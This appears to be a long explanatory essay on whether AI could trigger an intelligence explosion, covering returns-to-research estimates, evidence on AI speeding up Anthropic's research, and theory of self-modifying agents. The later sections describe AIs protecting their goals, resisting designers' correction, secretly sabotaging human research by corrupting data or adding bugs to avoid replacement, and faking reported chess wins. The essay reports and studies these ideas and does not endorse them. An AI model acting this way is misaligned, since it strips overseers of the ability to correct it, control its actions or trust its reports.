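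Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never reach a singularity. A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is coming, since the doubling time can also shrink when every round of improvement takes the same time but brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

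Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might have four phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling. This ceiling could be well below the most intelligent mind possible, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data all have limits.

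If this is right, measuring r over a few years can show whether progress is accelerating but not how it will end, since a singularity depends on the whole future course of the curve. The absence of a singularity is also little comfort, because people would notice how much capability grows before it reaches a limit, and even steady exponential growth at machine speed could increase it enormously.

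### What A measures

So far A has stood for efficiency, and a rise in A has meant more AI researchers on the same chips. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to illustrate the problem. If only the total amount of labour matters, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. The same doubt applies to large numbers of mediocre AI systems. But these AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

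Letting A stand for intelligence itself is harder, because people disagree about what intelligence is. Chollet, for example, defines it as efficiency in learning new abilities, not as the abilities themselves. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still need to agree on a numerical scale. If A grows exponentially, r is 1, but if the same machines are measured by the logarithm of A, growth is linear and r is 0. A claim about the size of r therefore means little unless it specifies how A is measured.

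A singularity remains after this change of scale, because the logarithm of A goes to infinity on the same date as A. Other changes of scale can remove it. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its average time between failures goes to infinity, but its share of correct answers only rises to 100%. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but a system could achieve that and still learn slowly or lack creativity.

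### Estimates of the returns

To find out whether λ is larger than β, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. They usually report the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Many papers also use r for this ratio. Like the returns exponent, it exceeds 1 only when λ is larger than β, but the two numbers usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

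Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published influential estimates in 2024. Their ratio for computer chess was 0.83, and Tadepalli calculates that their margin of error implies a range from 0.53 to 1.12. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, called their work the most detailed study so far. The paper concluded that the returns might be high enough for growth towards a singularity, but that the evidence was not conclusive. It also objected that the model includes only researchers' labour as a source of progress, when experiments that use a lot of computing power probably matter too.

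Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start with a ratio of 1.4 for computer vision and then adjust it. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for worsening returns by 2030. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and each of the five adjustments is larger than the 0.2 gap between their final figure and the threshold of 1.

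Davidson and Houlden's simulation has no singularity because they assume that the ratio falls steadily, reaching zero at a ceiling on efficiency. They guess that this ceiling is between a million and ten quadrillion times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. A ratio that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, so progress slows for the remaining five-sixths. Even so, they estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

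Much of the 60% estimate comes from their assumption that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up that lasted a year would produce four years of progress at the recent pace, even without further acceleration. The estimate therefore depends partly on their judgement about that first jump, which they base on small surveys of researchers, a simple economic model and their own guesses.

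Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure research effort in three fields of AI by the number of published papers. Their central estimates lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, but the whole 90% range is above 1 only for language models. They also warn that counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, average these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

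That forecast is fragile. If the same series continued, it would reach a singularity less than two months later, so the model is already close to where it must fail. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. Tadepalli points out that we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from growth data, but not their separate sizes, and the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. Halving both numbers leaves the ratio unchanged but delays the tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 32.

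Tadepalli's own model splits AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

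For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that output per unit of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives returns of 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that draw from the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

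In a 2026 paper on both hardware and software, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek also consider the tasks that still need people. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion, as long as automation of research in both areas advances fast enough.

The same records can support an explosion or rule one out, depending on how much of the progress is credited to computing power. Ho and Whitfill estimate that, in logarithmic terms, OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 a year after November 2022 and its spending on computing power by 1.3, while the efficiency of language models grew by 1.1. If staff alone produced the progress, the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. But if two-thirds of the credit belongs to computing power, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from its share of spending,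 research effort grew faster and the ratio is about 0.96. In an explosion driven by software alone, only the labour would keep growing, so they cut the ratio to a third of that, or about 0.3.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

Researchers short of computing power might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, or by running small ones and extrapolating to full size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how strongly firms change their mix of labour and computing power when the relative price of the two changes.

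If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for the standard model to apply, and an explosion is possible when λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits useful research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help.

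They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering the period from 2014 to 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the firms bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and computing power replace each other easily.

But frontier models also grew, so testing an idea at full size took much more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that counts how many near-frontier experiments a firm can afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet labour's share of spending fell. Firms kept paying for experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that staff could not replace them. This analysis gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable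 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two analyses disagree about whether the scarce input is raw computing power or full-sized experiments, and each has a serious weakness. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The analysis of experiments depends on a guess about how much computing power the firms use for research, which they don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the firms used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

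Even a σ below 1 could allow a large temporary speed-up. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. The pace would drop again as ideas got harder to find, but a laboratory could make many years' worth of progress first.

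Better evidence would require experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a shortage of computing power matters less. Testing this at the frontier would take a full-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

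## How much AI now speeds up its own development

People who claim that AI is speeding up its own development may mean that it writes much of the code, that it does some of the research, or that new models are improving faster than before. The first two can be true without the third, for example if much of the extra code isn't useful or if a shortage of computing power slows the research. Most of the public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic.

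### Code and staff estimates

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote over 80% of that code by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

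Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much extra research the extra code represents. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output if each line is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. In one common economic model, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of all other work, so eight times the code would give about 2.8 times the output if the other work stayed the same.

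Staff give higher figures. In March 2026 the median answer among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain as meaning that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

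People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are far better, but people's estimates still depend heavily on what they are asked. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

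### Doing research

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that real training runs have become 52 times faster. They show how quickly Claude has improved at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

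In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how far the agents closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

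Anthropic also tested models on smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

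*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the skill of choosing experiments from the skill of coding them. The tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, and at least two attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions. The best human attempt served as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

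Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. As with the returns exponent, whether there is acceleration depends on the measure. The multiplier is probably more relevant for a laboratory short of computing power, because doubling it is like doubling the hardware available for experiments, at least on tasks like these.

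When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the probability of runaway improvement from better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their tasks give quick, clear scores, which frontier research rarely does. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although a drop of that size on so few tasks could be chance. To avoid mistaking luck for progress, the best human experts measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored later improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

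None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the human experts' submissions did either. Most of the experts and most of the stronger models combined published techniques. The test therefore can't show whether AI lacks originality, because the experts set the standard without needing it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

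METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on whether models are improving faster. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October, holding about 15 interviews and examining data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

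METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

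Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. However, including the newer, unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that one could argue this from the released models alone.

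METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI now accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

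Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to speed up too. That is a reasonable motive, but he acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. Members of METR's team disagreed on how to interpret what they saw.

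The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just under 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. These estimates are too uncertain for anyone to say precisely when a company crosses such a threshold.

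### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both software and computing power for training. If the growth of computing power has not accelerated, software must be improving more than twice as fast, and she assumes a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better software requires both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, labour must be about 10 times as productive.

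Her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the staff's answers are too unreliable for the match to mean much. Her second step assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu's analysis of frontier experiments suggested that it can't, in which case extra labour alone could not have doubled the pace. If METR is right about the cause, its finding counts against that analysis, unless Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew faster or AI helped researchers choose more informative experiments.

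Cotra thinks better AI could speed up researchers further and the acceleration could compound very quickly. By her naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

Six weeks earlier, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop is far too weak for this. He calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the process even to sustain itself. In terms of Fermi's pile, k would be between 0.1 and 0.2, so a hundred improvements would lead to only 11 to 25 more before the process died out. Like Thorstad, Naam argues that research gets harder as it advances, and he thinks better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects very rapid progress, and he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could prove him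 wrong.

Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that Naam's case depends on many assumptions. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an intelligence explosion.

Naam also cited a lack of acceleration in the data. METR's report weakens that part of his case but doesn't refute his main claim, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress while a company keeps adding staff and chips from outside. Cotra and Naam both think that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the pace, but they disagree about whether it will improve enough. The pace should keep rising if Cotra is right, and level off or fall as problems get harder if Naam is right, unless companies add resources faster. One year of faster progress at one company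 can't settle this. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and it saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that forecast because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### What people still do

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, not by making important contributions on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". People still review code, which has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. They also decide which results to trust, when to abandon an approach and, above all, which problems to work on.

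Anthropic argues that progress can accelerate even if AI never learns to choose problems well. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does all of this work, each person can direct far more of it. But as in Thorstad's argument about delays, the work that people still do would limit the overall speed. A poor choice of direction would also waste much more work.

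There is little evidence on how well AI chooses research problems. TasteVal doesn't test this, because it gives every model its problem in advance. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. But those answers are based on other researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results.

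## Whether an agent can change itself and keep its goals

At Anthropic, people still decide which changes to make to Claude. An AI that made these decisions itself would have to consider that a change might make it better at reaching its goals, but might also change those goals.

### Why most goals favour both improvement and caution

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. He assumed that a system has some goal, which could be anything, and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.

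Improving itself is worth more to such a system than most other actions because the benefit lasts. If a chess program finds a way to search twice as fast, it will play better in every later game. But a change that slightly altered its goals would also last, and would make its whole future worse as judged by its present goals. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, makes it want to burn them. He therefore expected AI systems to deliberate carefully before changing themselves, study their own workings in detail, and state their goals explicitly so that later versions could preserve them.

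He expected these explicit goals to take the form of a utility function, because an agent whose preferences don't fit one can waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without being better off. Business competition and natural selection act only against the weaknesses that rivals happen to exploit, whereas a self-improving AI could look for all its weaknesses and remove any that took few resources to fix. It would then protect its utility function from change, because it can expect more of what it now values if its later versions value the same things.

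This gives an agent a reason to protect its goals, but it may still risk them for a large enough gain. Suppose a change would let the book-loving agent collect 20% more books, with some risk that it would lose interest and collect none. If it wants to maximise the expected number of books, it should accept any risk below one in six. If failure would instead turn it into an arsonist that burned books as fast as the improved agent would have collected them, the limit falls to one in twelve. An agent may therefore risk losing its goals in order to achieve more of them, and it may take another such risk the next time it changes itself.

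Omohundro also named three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere. First, the function might refer to itself. For example, if it values the time during which the stored function equals zero, the agent does best by overwriting it. Second, an agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expected to use. Third, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let its rivals see this, which makes its threats believable.

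Omohundro regarded these as odd cases, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) treat the strategic one as a possible drive in its own right. They argue that an AI might change its utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail more effectively, if others can see at least part of it. AIs in highly competitive surroundings might even converge on nearly the same utility function. If so, an AI's goals would be least stable where its rivals were most powerful, whatever goals its designers had given it.

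*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, objects that if an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, people should show the same drives. But people don't maximise expected utility, and some avoid becoming more rational. Omohundro had cited the money people spend on self-improvement, then about $8 billion a year, as evidence for the drives. Both observations are weak evidence about self-modifying AI, because people can't rewrite their own brains. The objection does show that the drives depend on pursuing goals consistently, which an intelligent system might not do. Researchers have to observe a particular AI to find out how consistently it pursues its goals.

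Omohundro thought it hopeless to stop a capable system from improving itself. If designers denied it access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build a second program to do the thinking it could not do itself. Both examples apply only if the system wants to improve itself, an assumption that the law professor Peter Salib disputes.

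### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) accepts that an AI would protect its goals and argues that it would therefore avoid creating a more capable successor. People who fear superintelligent AI usually make three claims: that a very capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals give it a reason to seek power and resources, and that aligning it (giving it the goals its makers intend) is hard. Salib argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI would have the same reasons to fear it.

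He illustrates this with an AI that makes paper clips. It could give its successor a copy of the objective that its own designers used to train it. But if that objective rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the first AI will have to compete with a stronger one for the same metal.

The AI could avoid this rivalry by training the successor on an objective they share. However, an AI doesn't necessarily value the objective it was trained on. It may have learned to value something that usually accompanied reward, such as bending metal into clips. Its successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would then make more clips, which is what the training objective measures, but it would be useless to an AI that cares about bending.

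Researchers observed this kind of mismatch in an experiment that Salib describes. An AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI that learned a goal this way could not easily pass it on, because the goal would be spread across billions of weights that nobody can read.

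Salib also considers safer methods. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal were to personally bend as much metal as possible, every copy would be a competitor. Running on faster hardware would be less risky, but the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and its priorities might change if it ran much faster.

Salib argues that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of self-improvement, and aligning a successor. If it can improve itself before it recognises the risk, it will make some progress and then stop. If it has already learned to align successors, it has no need to stop. Salib thinks AIs will most probably recognise the risk first and learn alignment last, because most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance the state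 of AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have a say.

At present, AIs have little say in whether more capable models are built. Salib concedes that people could push AI beyond human ability without its cooperation, and current practice comes close to this. Anthropic decides whether to train another model, no matter how much of the code Claude writes, and it doesn't need Claude to want one. The recent speed-up at Anthropic doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which is about AIs that can act on their own preferences. But it does mean that an AI's reluctance would give people little protection while developers control the process. Salib also accepts that people could use a narrow system with no model of its own goals as a tool for AI research, and such a system would have no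 reason to hesitate.

AIs might also improve themselves because they feared that other AIs would do so first. Salib replies that AIs could cooperate better than people, for example by showing one another their code, and that at first there would be few of them. He suggests that they might even obstruct human research, by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building a superintelligence that would destroy the existing AIs. But an AI able and willing to secretly sabotage its developers would already be dangerous.

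Salib adds that AIs have their own reason to obstruct research, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But the prospect of being replaced could also push an AI to improve itself. If it expects to be replaced next year by a model whose goals it can't influence, refusing to improve itself won't save its goals, and even a small chance of aligning its own successor is better than none. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that can expect to keep control of its future if it does nothing.

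### How three kinds of agent judge the same change

Omohundro and Salib both assume that an agent judges its future by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it does depends on how the agent calculates value. In the paper's model, the agent chooses an action in the world at every step, and also chooses the utility function it will use from the next step on, with no limit on which function it can pick. Real agents have less freedom, so if an agent keeps its goals under these conditions, restricting its options won't make it less safe in this respect.

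Let u be the agent's current utility function and u′ the one it would have after the change. Let π be its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and π′ the policy that it would follow after the change. V is the value of everything that happens later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, each of which maximises the expected value of a different quantity:

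- A hedonistic agent maximises u′ + γV(π). It judges each future moment by the utility function that it will have then.
- An ignorant agent maximises u + γV(π). It judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent maximises u + γV(π′). It also uses its current utility function, but it takes into account that its changed self will choose the later actions.

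Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose that a win is worth 1, that the agent wins 80% of its games when it tries, and that it would lose every later game if it made the change. If γ is 0.9, a certain win in every game from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. The agent chooses its play in the current game at the same time as the change, so it still plays that game properly.

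| Agent | Value without the change | Value with the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it expects a perfect score in every game. Afterwards it might not care whether anyone shuts it down, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, in which case it could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess whether or not it makes the change, so it is indifferent. It is therefore liable to damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock because its plans ignore harm to its own computer. Only the realistic agent recognises that the change would stop it from winning and that this matters.

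Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as it loses nothing by that standard. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition, so their result still holds if the agent chooses at random between equally good options. They admit that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition, since it maximises the same quantity they use to judge it, but they also prove that it keeps performing well with unlimited freedom to modify itself.

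The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent always finds the best action, however much computing that takes. Agents with limited reasoning can do much worse.
- It knows exactly what every change would do to it.
- Changing itself affects the world only through the actions it then takes.
- Nobody else can change it.
- Its utility is a discounted sum of scores between 0 and 1.

The second assumption is far from true of today's language models, because nobody can predict a modified model's behaviour by reading its new weights. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The proof also covers only changes to the utility function. The realistic agent might leave that function alone and alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, which would be a form of wireheading.

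Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent preserves whatever goals it started with, including mistaken ones. If its designers find an error in its utility function and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current values. It may also stop itself from trying random actions, which its designers had included to help it learn how the world works. An agent that keeps its goals through every change is therefore safe only if its designers gave it the right goals or a goal that includes accepting correction.

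### A machine that waits for proof

A realistic agent needs to know what a change will do before making it. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, the cost of computing and its utility function. It then works as follows:

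1. While the problem solver deals with the world, the proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It gives more time to programs that it initially considers more probable, which usually means shorter ones.
2. These small programs can also propose a replacement for any part of the machine's code, including the proof searcher. They can add a line to a proof only by using an axiom, a rule of logic or a direct reading of the machine's memory, so they can't insert a false step.
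3. The machine looks for a proof of one particular statement: that switching to the proposed code at a stated time gives higher expected utility than continuing with the present code.
4. When it finds such a proof, it checks that the stated time has not already passed. It then waits for that time and hands control to the new code.

In step 3, a proposed change has to beat continuing with the present code, which includes continuing to search for other changes. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes, 110 if it makes the proposed change now, and 125 if it keeps searching, because it would probably find a better rewrite. The machine should then wait. As long as its axioms are correct, it won't find a proof that switching now is better.

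Schmidhuber calls every rewrite "globally optimal". His theorem states that if the axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction), any switch the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for a later alternative. The machine therefore doesn't accept a small gain that would make it miss a larger one. The proof must also account for any further rewrites that the first one leads to. When asked what would prevent later changes from being destructive, Schmidhuber answered that the machine would not make the first change unless it had proved that change useful for everything that follows.

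The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever change itself. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. It also has to ignore any whose proof would take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber points out that the machine need not calculate exact utilities to prove that a change is useful. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment the change takes. He thinks the limits of proof shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much about an improvement that nobody can prove useful. But engineers regularly adopt such improvements because of test results. Schmidhuber's own earlier programs also changed themselves without proof, then undid the changes that were not followed by faster reward.

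The theorem also does not guarantee that the axioms are true. Consistent axioms can still be false, for example if one of them describes a broken sensor as reliable. The machine could then prove that a disastrous change was an improvement. Writing accurate axioms for a chessboard is easy, but nobody knows how to write them for a hospital or a financial market.

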